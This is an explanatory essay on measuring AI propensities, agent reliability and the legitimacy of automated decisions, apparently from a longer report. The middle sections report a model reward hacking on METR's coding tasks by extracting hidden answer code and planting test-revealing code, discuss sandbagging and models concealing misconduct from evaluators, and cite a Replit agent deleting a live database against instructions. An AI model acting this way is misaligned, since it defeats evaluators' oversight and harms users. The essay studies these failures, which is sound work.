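In most item response studies, researchers estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of everyone who took the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-4.1, read each question alongside a written rubric with levels from −3 to +3. It worked outwards from 0, judging at each level whether a system with that much bias would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time. A system's estimate therefore depends on GPT-4.1's judgement but not on which other systems the researchers tested.

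Once the intervals are fixed, the researchers estimate the system's propensity, θ, as the value that makes its actual successes and failures most probable. If a system passes questions whose upper limit is 2 and fails those whose upper limit is 1, its propensity probably lies between 1 and 2. Propensity is harder to estimate for a system near the middle of the scale, because it passes nearly every question, and that result is consistent with many values of θ.

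### Pushing models in both directions

The experiments covered four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge). Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used generative AI tools to produce about 350 multiple-choice questions for each. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. One question describes a red car that does 19.2 miles to the gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. A model that can compare these numbers should pick the yellow car unless a colour preference affects its choice.

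The experiment covered ten open-weight models from six families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered under seven standing instructions, ranging from an extreme bias in one direction to an extreme bias in the other, and once with no instruction. Gemma 3's estimated risk aversion was −2.22 under the most reckless instruction and 2.41 under the most cautious, compared with −0.20 with no instruction. The requested and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or more in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Extraversion was the exception, with only four of the twelve models reaching 0.9.

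These results support the second meaning of "measured separately", that one property can change while the other stays fixed. The researchers didn't retrain the models between conditions, so each model's underlying knowledge stayed the same, but they didn't check whether its abilities held up under every instruction. The instructions also nearly dictated the answers. The one for strong risk aversion said to take the safer option unless the risky one offered a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value, or the safe one meant a significant guaranteed loss. Part of the change in behaviour was therefore obedience to instructions, which itself takes ability. Llama 3.2, one of the smallest models, scored slightly below zero on ultracrepidarianism even under the strongest instruction to speak beyond its knowledge. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could not tell whether it was unable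 to follow the instruction or resisted it.

Some estimates for models without any instruction are weak. GPT-4o and o1 both scored −1.34 on risk aversion, which would indicate a taste for risk, but the fitted curve explained essentially nothing about which questions they got wrong. Its goodness of fit was −0.03, where 1 is a perfect fit, so the small standard error of 0.02 doesn't make the estimate reliable. This matters because someone choosing a system wants to know how it normally behaves, not only how much a researcher's instructions can change its behavior.

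### Does propensity improve a forecast?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested the third meaning, whether each measure adds predictive power. They used 360 questions with accompanying passages, half of which did not contain the answer, in which case the correct response was to say so. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would answer correctly, using ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. They then added the question's interval for ultracrepidarianism and compared the AUC of the predictions with and without it.

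Across the nine models with listed results, each tested under three levels of instruction, adding the interval raised the average AUC from 0.667 to 0.683. It helped in 18 of the 27 cases. The largest gain, from 0.815 to 0.864, was for Gemma 3 under an instruction to overreach.

A repeat of the comparison used six existing tests not designed around a propensity, including the LSAT and the SAT. It covered twelve models and the three propensities other than colour preference. When the classifier had trained on other questions from the same six tests, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero. When it predicted answers on a test it had never seen, the gain was 0.019, and ten of the twelve models showed a gain (p = 0.007). The unseen test is the more realistic condition, since a deployed system will meet tasks that its evaluators did not foresee. The p-value is probably too low,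 because its calculation treats the twelve models as independent, although several belong to the same family and all answered the same questions.

The added information described the questions, and the classifier did not use any system's estimated θ. The gain shows that knowing which tendencies hurt performance on a question helps predict failures that ability ratings miss. To show that a system's own propensity score predicts its conduct, researchers would need to estimate θ for many systems on one set of tasks and use it to predict which of them will misbehave on another.

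### From four propensities to twenty-eight

Only one of the four propensities, ultracrepidarianism, has much to do with trustworthiness. It is close to what an official would want to know, which is whether a system tends to declare a claimant ineligible when the file doesn't settle the matter. A preference for red is only a convenient test of the method. None of the four covers keeping to an authorised scope, reporting its actions honestly, or avoiding irreversible actions. Even a complete set of propensities would leave out what the model doesn't control, such as whether the office has legal authority to automate the decision or whether anyone keeps the log.

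The two-sided model would suit some of the missing tendencies, such as a system's readiness to refer cases to a human. A benefits system that never refers a case will decide some that it shouldn't, while one that refers every case leaves officials with the work it was meant to do. The acceptable range would depend on the case, since a routine change of address may need no referral but a decision to stop someone's only income may always need one.

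*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., October 2026) is a much larger collection, with rubrics and 8,376 questions for 28 propensities drawn mostly from research on people. Several are closer to trustworthiness than the original four, including conscientiousness, Machiavellianism, conformity and the need for power. The scenarios are also closer to trustworthiness. In one example from the cooperativeness rubric, a compromised colleague asks the system to help bypass the airlock of a secure laboratory, and the right response is to refuse.

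Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery of tests to estimate any system's propensity. GPT-4o wrote each question for a target interval, and they checked whether GPT-5.1 could recover that interval by rating the question without seeing the target. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%.

The 83.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who chose the interval from −2 to +2 every time, without reading anything, would score 67%. The questions are divided equally among six target intervals, and four of the six lie within one level of that interval. Romero and colleagues also point out that there is no ground truth to compare with, because the same rubrics guided both the writing and the rating.

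Every target interval in the battery extends to one end of the scale, so each question tests for either too much of a propensity or too little, but not both. Researchers can still locate a system on the scale by giving it questions of both kinds. The 28 propensities may not all be distinct, however. The battery has separate question sets for the need for power and for power as a value because psychologists distinguish the two in people. Romero and colleagues say this distinction has yet to be shown in AI systems.

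### When cheating changes the capability score

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could exclude the effect of ability by asking easy questions. Evaluators who want to find the limits of a model's ability have to set hard tasks, where the effect of the model's conduct is much more difficult to exclude. The clearest case is the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), which tests AI models independently of their developers.

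METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimated the model's horizon using over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. This works like the standard item response model, with human working time as the task's difficulty and the horizon as the AI's ability.

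GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed what the final tests would check. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

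| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

*Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, from METR.*

Transformer notes that, by the usual rule, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than twenty times higher. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

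A simplified example shows why no scoring rule solves the problem. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It works honestly on 40 of them and solves 10, and it produces the expected output on the other 60 by cheating. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 25% if the evaluators drop those runs. The evaluators want to know how many of the 100 tasks the model would have solved honestly. The answer could be anything from 10 to 70, because they never saw an honest attempt at the other 60. Dropping those runs gives the right figure only if the model could have solved 25% of those tasks honestly. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it, 25% is too high. If it cheats whenever it finds a shortcut, even on tasks it could easily solve, 25% may be too low.

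METR had a worse version of this problem, because dropping the runs with cheating left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. That is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Any score for reasoning capability assumes that the system tried to do the task and used only permitted means. That assumption usually causes no problems, and evaluators can measure capability without assessing conduct. For example, in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) concentrated on capability and did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also focused on capability, but the result still depended on the model's conduct.

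The right scoring rule also depends on what the measurement is for. A company that wants working software has no use for a program that only reproduces the expected test output, so it should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about a model breaking out of a secure environment might count the same run as evidence of skill, since finding an exploitable bug can be difficult.

Evaluators can better separate a model's ability from its tendency to cheat by fixing the bugs, explicitly forbidding shortcuts, and reporting the rate of cheating alongside the time horizon. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so the rate depends partly on the test. But these remedies work only for cheating that evaluators detect. An undetected cheat counts as an honest success, which both raises the model's measured ability and lowers its measured tendency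 to cheat.

Measurements of a model's conduct depend on its capability, because a more capable model may be better at hiding what it does. A low misconduct score can therefore mean that the model behaved well or that it hid its misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it thought OpenAI would probably have noticed worse tendencies too. It said it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, since they could have learned to evade detection.

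### Failing on purpose

Cheating makes a system look more capable than it is, while deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, makes it look less capable. For instance, a model might withhold correct answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and so appear safer than it is. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues created a mild version of this with their instructions for low ultracrepidarianism, which make models hesitant, so they may hold back answers they could have given.

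The standard item response model can detect deliberate underperformance when a system spoils answers regardless of difficulty. Suppose that every question has a slope of 1, and that a system with an ability of 2 deliberately spoils 30% of the answers it would have got right. On questions of difficulty 0, it scores 62% instead of 88%, about the same as an honest system with an ability of 0.5. But on very easy questions, of difficulty −4, the honest system would score 99% and the underperformer only 70%, and these unexpected errors would reveal the underperformance. If a system failed only the questions that a weaker system fails, there would be no such pattern, and the model would underestimate its ability.

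Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model scored poorly because it lacked the ability or because it held back. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models scored slightly lower than before on one set of biology tests and slightly higher on a harder set. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi wondered whether the models had recognised the tests and held back, but said this suspicion came more from a general worry about sandbagging than from the scores. A small drop could equally be due to chance or a real loss of ability. Success without cheating is good evidence that a model can do a task, but failure is evidence of inability only if the evaluators have a separate reason to believe the model was trying.

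## Are more capable agents more reliable?

An agent that completes a task without cheating can do the task, but it may still fail tomorrow or when a customer words the request differently. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a booking database, to complete a task in several steps, so its mistakes can take effect immediately. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite this case among others in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that an average success rate doesn't show how an agent fails, and they propose twelve metrics that do.

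### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers judge reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. By safety they mean only how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. They avoid the word "trustworthiness" because AI researchers also use it for fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, which their metrics don't cover.

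| Dimension | Metric | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory (distribution) | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory (sequence) | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and the number of calls are |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
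| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to each outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
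| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. Then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each, and both succeed in 40 of the 50 runs. The first always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. Its consistency score is 1, because failing every time is also consistent. The second solves each task in four of its five runs, so its score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. If someone picks one of the ten tasks at random and runs it five more times, the first agent has an 80% chance of succeeding every time. The second has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if its runs are independent. An office could use the first agent safely if it learned to recognise the two kinds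 of task the agent fails, but this approach wouldn't work for the second, whose failures are spread evenly across all ten tasks.

Five runs per task are few enough that chance inflates the score. If the second agent's true success rate is 80% on every task, it will sometimes succeed five times out of five by luck, and its average score will be 0.49 instead of 0.36. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20 instead of the intended 0. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard that Rabanser and colleagues maintain, the formula corrects an earlier version. That version gave a task 0 unless all its runs agreed, so four successes in five scored no better than an even split.

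The two trajectory metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. If it looks up a booking, checks the policy and issues a refund in one run, but checks the policy first in the next, it takes the same mix of actions in a different order. Princeton's *Methodology* page specifies that only successful runs count toward these metrics, since failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

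Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy and caps the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.90. Because the ratio compares totals, an agent that solved just as many tasks after the rewording would score 1, even if they were different tasks.

The overall score is a plain average:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

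Here predictability is the Brier score alone.

### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. They chose this method because ordinary users can't inspect the internal probabilities of commercial models. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten confidence bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the success rate. Discrimination is the AUC of these ratings, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The Brier score here is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

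Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that review code. One reports 70% confidence every time. The other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, their scores are:

| | Always reports 70% | Reports 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

*Calculated from the formulas.*

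The second agent is less well calibrated but far more useful, because a person could check only its low-confidence reviews and catch every error. The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a person choose which reviews to check. Both agents' ratings come after the work is finished, so an official can use them to decide which completed cases to look at again, but not to stop a payment that has already gone out.

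### Why safety stays out of the average

For safety, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run and look for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the worst one in a task counts. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

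An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with severity 0.5, scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, with severity 1, also scores 0.99. Over 10,000 cases, the first would commit 200 moderate violations and the second would commit 100 of the most severe kind. If a moderate violation is a late letter and a most severe one cuts off someone's only income, few offices would consider the two agents equivalent.

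Averaging safety into the reliability score would hide the danger further. If safety were a fourth equal part of the score, a drop in safety from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the total by 0.0025, and a rise of 0.01 in robustness would cancel it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat any deterioration as a hard constraint. This solves only part of the problem, because the two agents still have the same safety score. A buyer needs to see the rate and severity of violations separately, and preferably the violations themselves.

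### What the experiments found

The study tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. They ran each task five times, used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction, injected faults into tool calls and changed the format of the data.

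They concluded that over 24 months accuracy had risen rapidly but reliability had improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. For example, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released eleven months later, while reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.1% and reliability from 0.81 to 0.86.

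More accurate agents are nevertheless more reliable on the whole. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, the rank correlation between accuracy and the overall reliability score is 0.88. The components differ widely:

| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.85 |
| Compliance | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.57 |
| Robustness | 0.50 |
| Discrimination | 0.42 |
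| Prompt robustness | 0.15 |

*Calculated from the averages over both benchmarks that Princeton publishes.*

With only 15 agents, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.8, so the order of the middle rows could easily change. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is harder to attribute to chance, and much of it follows from how the scores are calculated. An agent that always claimed complete certainty would have a calibration score and a Brier score equal to its accuracy. If it became more accurate, both scores would rise even if it were no better at predicting when it would fail.

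Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent in the study, has an average accuracy of 80.0%, a calibration score of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.81, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than guessing. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but that discrimination has not improved on GAIA. Some of the improvement in calibration probably comes from accuracy rising to match the confidence that models already expressed. On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident. For most of them, keeping only the highest-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than keeping answers at random, though it worked modestly better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

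Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeded in only 16.7% of runs, scored 0.80 because it failed so consistently, so the metric means little without accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Consistency also depended on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. All 15 agents were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. Some gap is likely for any agent, since a change of order affects only the order metric.

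Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than the others, but they showed no significant advantage in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on τ-bench. The comparison may understate their consistency because Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling for the other models, which providers don't allow for reasoning models.

Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 when tools failed, but only two did when the instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble with changes in wording. The difference may be partly because the tool-failure test is milder. In the paper's outline, the software injects a fault into 20% of calls, then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail for 10.5%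 of these faults. If the software follows this outline, an error reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls, whereas the rewording affects every task.

Compliance improved the most clearly. The least accurate agent broke no rules in 67% of tasks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash broke none in 99%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but in the tracker, nine of the 15 agents had an average severity above 0.5, the weight for a medium violation.

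These averages can be based on very few cases. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 60.3%, a compliance of 94.9% and an average severity of 0.625. The first two figures match 47 and 74 out of 78 runs, which would be three runs per task instead of the five that the paper describes. In that case, the average severity is based on four violations, and reclassifying one from high to medium would lower the average to 0.5.

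### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, unless they are perfectly accurate. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully claim complete confidence every time. One could therefore argue that developers should keep improving accuracy and let reliability follow. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy, where it is true by definition, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

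The tracker supports the reply at the levels of accuracy it covers. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeds in 52.8% of runs and another agent in 50.3%, so accuracy alone would not help a company choose between them. Gemini has higher outcome consistency (0.73 against 0.55) but lower prompt robustness (0.76 against 0.96). A company that runs the same standard job every night might therefore prefer Gemini, while one whose customers write in many styles might prefer the other agent.

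However, the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is its score if its failures are spread evenly over all tasks.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Wrong decisions in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 500 |
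| 99% | 0.96 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 10 |

*Calculated from the formula; the last consistency figure is 0.996 before rounding.*

As accuracy rises, measuring outcome consistency becomes redundant long before measuring discrimination or robustness does. At 80% accuracy, roughly that of the best agents in the study, outcome consistency can still be anything from 0.36 to 1, but at 99% it is almost fixed. Discrimination keeps its full range at any accuracy below 100%. So does robustness, since an agent with 99% accuracy on the original instructions could still do much worse on reworded ones. Even at 99% accuracy, an agent makes 100 wrong decisions in 10,000, which is serious if each one stops a family's income, and it matters whether those errors could happen to anyone or all involve, say, foreign documents.

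In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that reliability would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that accuracy, but list this possibility among the ways they could be wrong. They concede that slower progress in reliability need not be slow in absolute terms. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear because they think that going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

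How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how the gains are compared. Between the least and the most accurate agents in the tracker, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. The gap looks smaller when measured by how far each falls short of a perfect score, since the failure rate falls by 76% and the shortfall in reliability by about half. Because the two scales have no common unit, "lags behind" is a safer description for agents such as the two Gemini models than for the field as a whole.

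### Limits of the evidence

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only two benchmarks, with a single scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Another scaffold might retry failed calls or ask the user to confirm a purchase, which could give the same model a quite different reliability profile.

Errors in a benchmark can look like faults in an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability of 0.56 on the original τ-bench tasks, compared with 71.8% and 0.78 on the 26 checked tasks. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and is confident in its answer looks overconfident. GAIA could instead make agents look better than they were, because they could find the answers in a file on the test system or on websites that host the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues cut off access to these answers before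 producing the final results.

The safety scores are based on GPT-4o's ratings, which the researchers have not yet validated against human reviewers. The formula that converts these ratings into scores is also lenient. GPT-4o is told to rate the exposure of personal information as high severity, at 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula treats any rating up to 8 as medium and gives it half weight.

It is also unknown whether the metrics predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues examined three real failures, including the Replit deletion and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and named the metrics that could have given warning. They suggest that calibration tests would have exposed the chatbot's overconfidence. This is plausible, but they chose the metrics to fit failures they already knew about and did not test the systems involved. A stronger test would score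 agents before release and check whether the scores help predict which ones cause incidents, after accounting for accuracy.

### A wider definition of reliability

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) keep the four dimensions and add two for systems that act on the world or retain memory: recoverability (detecting, stopping and reversing failures) and governability (auditing and constraining a system's decisions over time). They also recommend counting how often k repeated trials all succeed without side effects, which would distinguish the two agents that each succeed 80% of the time.

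Pan and colleagues start from the classical engineering definition, in which a system is reliable if it performs its function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to agents, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure and nobody can list the requests an agent will receive. Pan and colleagues treat the same gaps as a reason for caution, and would not accept a claim of reliability without a definition of failure, a stated range of use and documented evidence. Neither benchmark score meets that standard, since five runs of a fixed set of tasks don't measure performance over a period of use.

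Records of self-driving cars on Californian roads from 2017 to 2019 illustrate the care needed to measure changes in reliability. They list 479 occasions when a car left autonomous mode. A count alone favours companies that drove little, so the analysis used the rate per mile driven. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the trend could not be distinguished from zero after allowing for how much the monthly counts fluctuated.

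Pan and colleagues also make sound reasoning part of reliability. By their definition, an agent fails if it reaches a correct answer through an invalid argument, and succeeds if it notices a gap in its argument and asks a person for help. This definition would suit a benefits office, which has to defend its reasons on appeal. But it would also build reasoning capability into the reliability score, so the two could hardly diverge in the data. Sound reasoning is also difficult to check, since reasoning traces can mislead, as Pan and colleagues warn.

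### Consistent in pursuit of what?

All twelve metrics depend on how someone defines success or a violation. Rabanser and colleagues caution that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share. Suppose a benefits office counts a case as a success when it closes within a week, and its agent closes cases by stopping payments whenever a form is late. The agent is consistent if it does this every time, robust if it does so however claimants word their explanations and whichever tool fails, and calibrated if it reports 99% confidence that each case will close and 99% of them do.

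An agent that always stops claimants' payments when a form is late would score almost perfectly on consistency, robustness and calibration. It would also score perfectly on compliance, unless someone had written a rule against the practice. A less reliable agent would score worse but leave some claimants with their money, and none of these metrics measures whether the office had the authority to adopt the practice.

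## How can one test whether a decision was made with proper authority?

A benefits office might use an agent that stops payments whenever a form is late. The law may require this, or the office may have no power to do it. To find out which, an assessor has to look beyond the agent and check the law, the procedure, what the office told the claimant, and who could have overruled the decision.

### Correct without authority, wrong with it

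If a tax inspector makes an arithmetic error and demands €950 when you owe €900, in most legal systems his demand binds you until he corrects it or you win an appeal, because he has the power to assess tax. A neighbour who correctly works out that you owe the state €900 doesn't have that power, so she can't take the money from your bank account.

People need decisions that bind even when they are wrong, because they disagree about which ones are wrong. If a tax demand were binding only when correct, anyone who disputed the sum could ignore it. But a court may treat a demand as void if the inspector had no jurisdiction, and an inspector who got most cases wrong would soon lose his authority.

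*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* imagines an AI that carries out every task flawlessly once someone has specified the goal. It makes no factual errors, shows no bias and can explain how each output follows from its instructions. People would still have to decide which goals to pursue, whose interests count and who answers for the result. The thought experiment clearly separates performance from authority, but it assumes that the AI lacks authority, so it can't prove that performance never confers any.

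The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that performing well sometimes confers authority. On his account, an authority is legitimate over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by judging for herself. This fits a pharmacist's instructions about a dose, and it would give a more accurate system a stronger claim to obedience. It fits a decision to stop someone's benefits less well, because the benefits office is deciding between the claimant's interests and those of taxpayers, not helping her act on her own reasons.

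### Four accounts of legitimacy

The simplest account is that a decision is legitimate if it was authorised, meaning that someone entitled to grant the power to make it did so, usually by law. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. An assessor can look up whether such a law exists. But a law can authorise an unjust rule, and legislators may have granted a power long before anyone imagined the software that now exercises it.

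On accounts based on fair procedure, proper authority depends on whether the person affected could put her case, whether the decider was impartial and whether similar cases got similar treatment. Automation can remove these protections without anyone deciding to do so. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who found that agencies may in effect change a rule by updating a model, without the public consultation that a rule change normally involves.

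Another account requires that the people affected by a decision be able to get reasons they can understand and judge. A probability score is not enough. *When AI Does the Work* argues that a score or a generated explanation helps only if someone can test it, for instance by showing a caseworker that it depends on a mistaken address.

Democratic control concerns who wrote the rules and whether the people living under them can change them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* applies this test to Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post and publishes reasoned opinions. The board may make moderation less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. A single decision by the company could therefore meet the standards for procedure and reasons but fail the one for democratic control. The test doesn't fit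 some private decisions well, since a shop doesn't need a vote before it refuses someone credit.

### Is opacity itself a defect?

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that opacity itself makes a decision less legitimate, because even an accurate decision looks arbitrary to someone who can't find out why it went against her. The article distinguishes opacity caused by a model's complexity from opacity caused by a company keeping the model secret. Where explaining every output is infeasible, it would accept published principles for the system, short letters in plain language when the consequences are serious, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed.

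Juries in England and the United States convict people without giving reasons, yet few people think this makes the verdicts illegitimate. The trial takes place in public, the judge explains the law in open court, and the defendant can appeal. On one view, opacity is dangerous only because it can hide other defects, such as prejudice or a missing legal power, so it does no further harm if outsiders can rule those out in some other way.

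The two sides would agree about most cases where benefits are stopped without explanation, because a claimant who doesn't know the reason can hardly decide whether to appeal. They would disagree about an opaque decision that a tribunal later confirmed with full reasons. Those who consider opacity a defect in itself would still call the original decision illegitimate, while those who object only to what opacity hides would say the tribunal had shown that nothing was wrong.

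An assessor can leave this unsettled but has to avoid counting the same failure twice. One workable rule is that legitimacy covers whether the claimant received usable reasons, and visibility covers whether outsiders can reconstruct what the system did.

### Why accurate prediction does not justify a decision

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and base a decision on the prediction. COMPAS, for example, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and American courts use its scores in deciding whom to release before trial. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential systems as case studies, and argued that the same seven criticisms applied to all of them. They conclude that people should consider any such system illegitimate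 until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws.

One criticism is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a model flags 100 claimants as likely to miss an interview, 80 of them would miss it, and the benefits office stops payments to all 100. If a text message would have got 50 of the 80 to attend, and stopping payments makes nobody more likely to attend, the office has made a bad decision based on a fairly accurate prediction. The model's accuracy doesn't measure what a text message would have achieved. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) likewise argues that researchers who study isolated prediction tasks miss much of what matters about automated decision systems, and proposes studying these systems as interventions.

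Developers can also predict only what they can measure. Arrest records don't show who committed a crime, so a model that predicts arrests accurately may mainly predict where the police patrol. The remaining criticisms are that the training data may come from people or circumstances unlike those the model is used on, that nobody can predict some social outcomes well, that errors fall unequally on different groups, that people learn to game the system, and that those affected have few ways to contest the result. The last problem is especially hard to fix for predictions, because a claimant who can show that she did not hide any savings still can't show that she won't do so next year.

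In their February 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues wrote that these concerns made predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate. In the 2024 journal version, they wrote instead that the concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. A developer could in principle answer the 2024 claim with a better system, but the 2023 claim puts the burden of proof on the developer even if the system performs well.

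One objection to both versions is that human officials make predictions too. A judge's guess about whether a defendant will reoffend may be less accurate than COMPAS and no easier to contest, so anyone arguing against the software has to compare it with the people it replaces. The argument also doesn't cover systems that only establish present facts. For example, an agent that checks whether a form arrived on time makes no predictions, and whether the office may use it depends on the law and the procedure.

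### Five checks

Assessors can turn the accounts into questions about a sample of individual decisions.

| Check | Question | Where to look | Fact or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Did the law let this office decide this matter in this way? | Statutes and delegations of power | Mostly fact, but unclear wording needs interpretation |
| Rule in force | Did the rule apply on the date of the decision? | Dated rulebook and software version | Fact |
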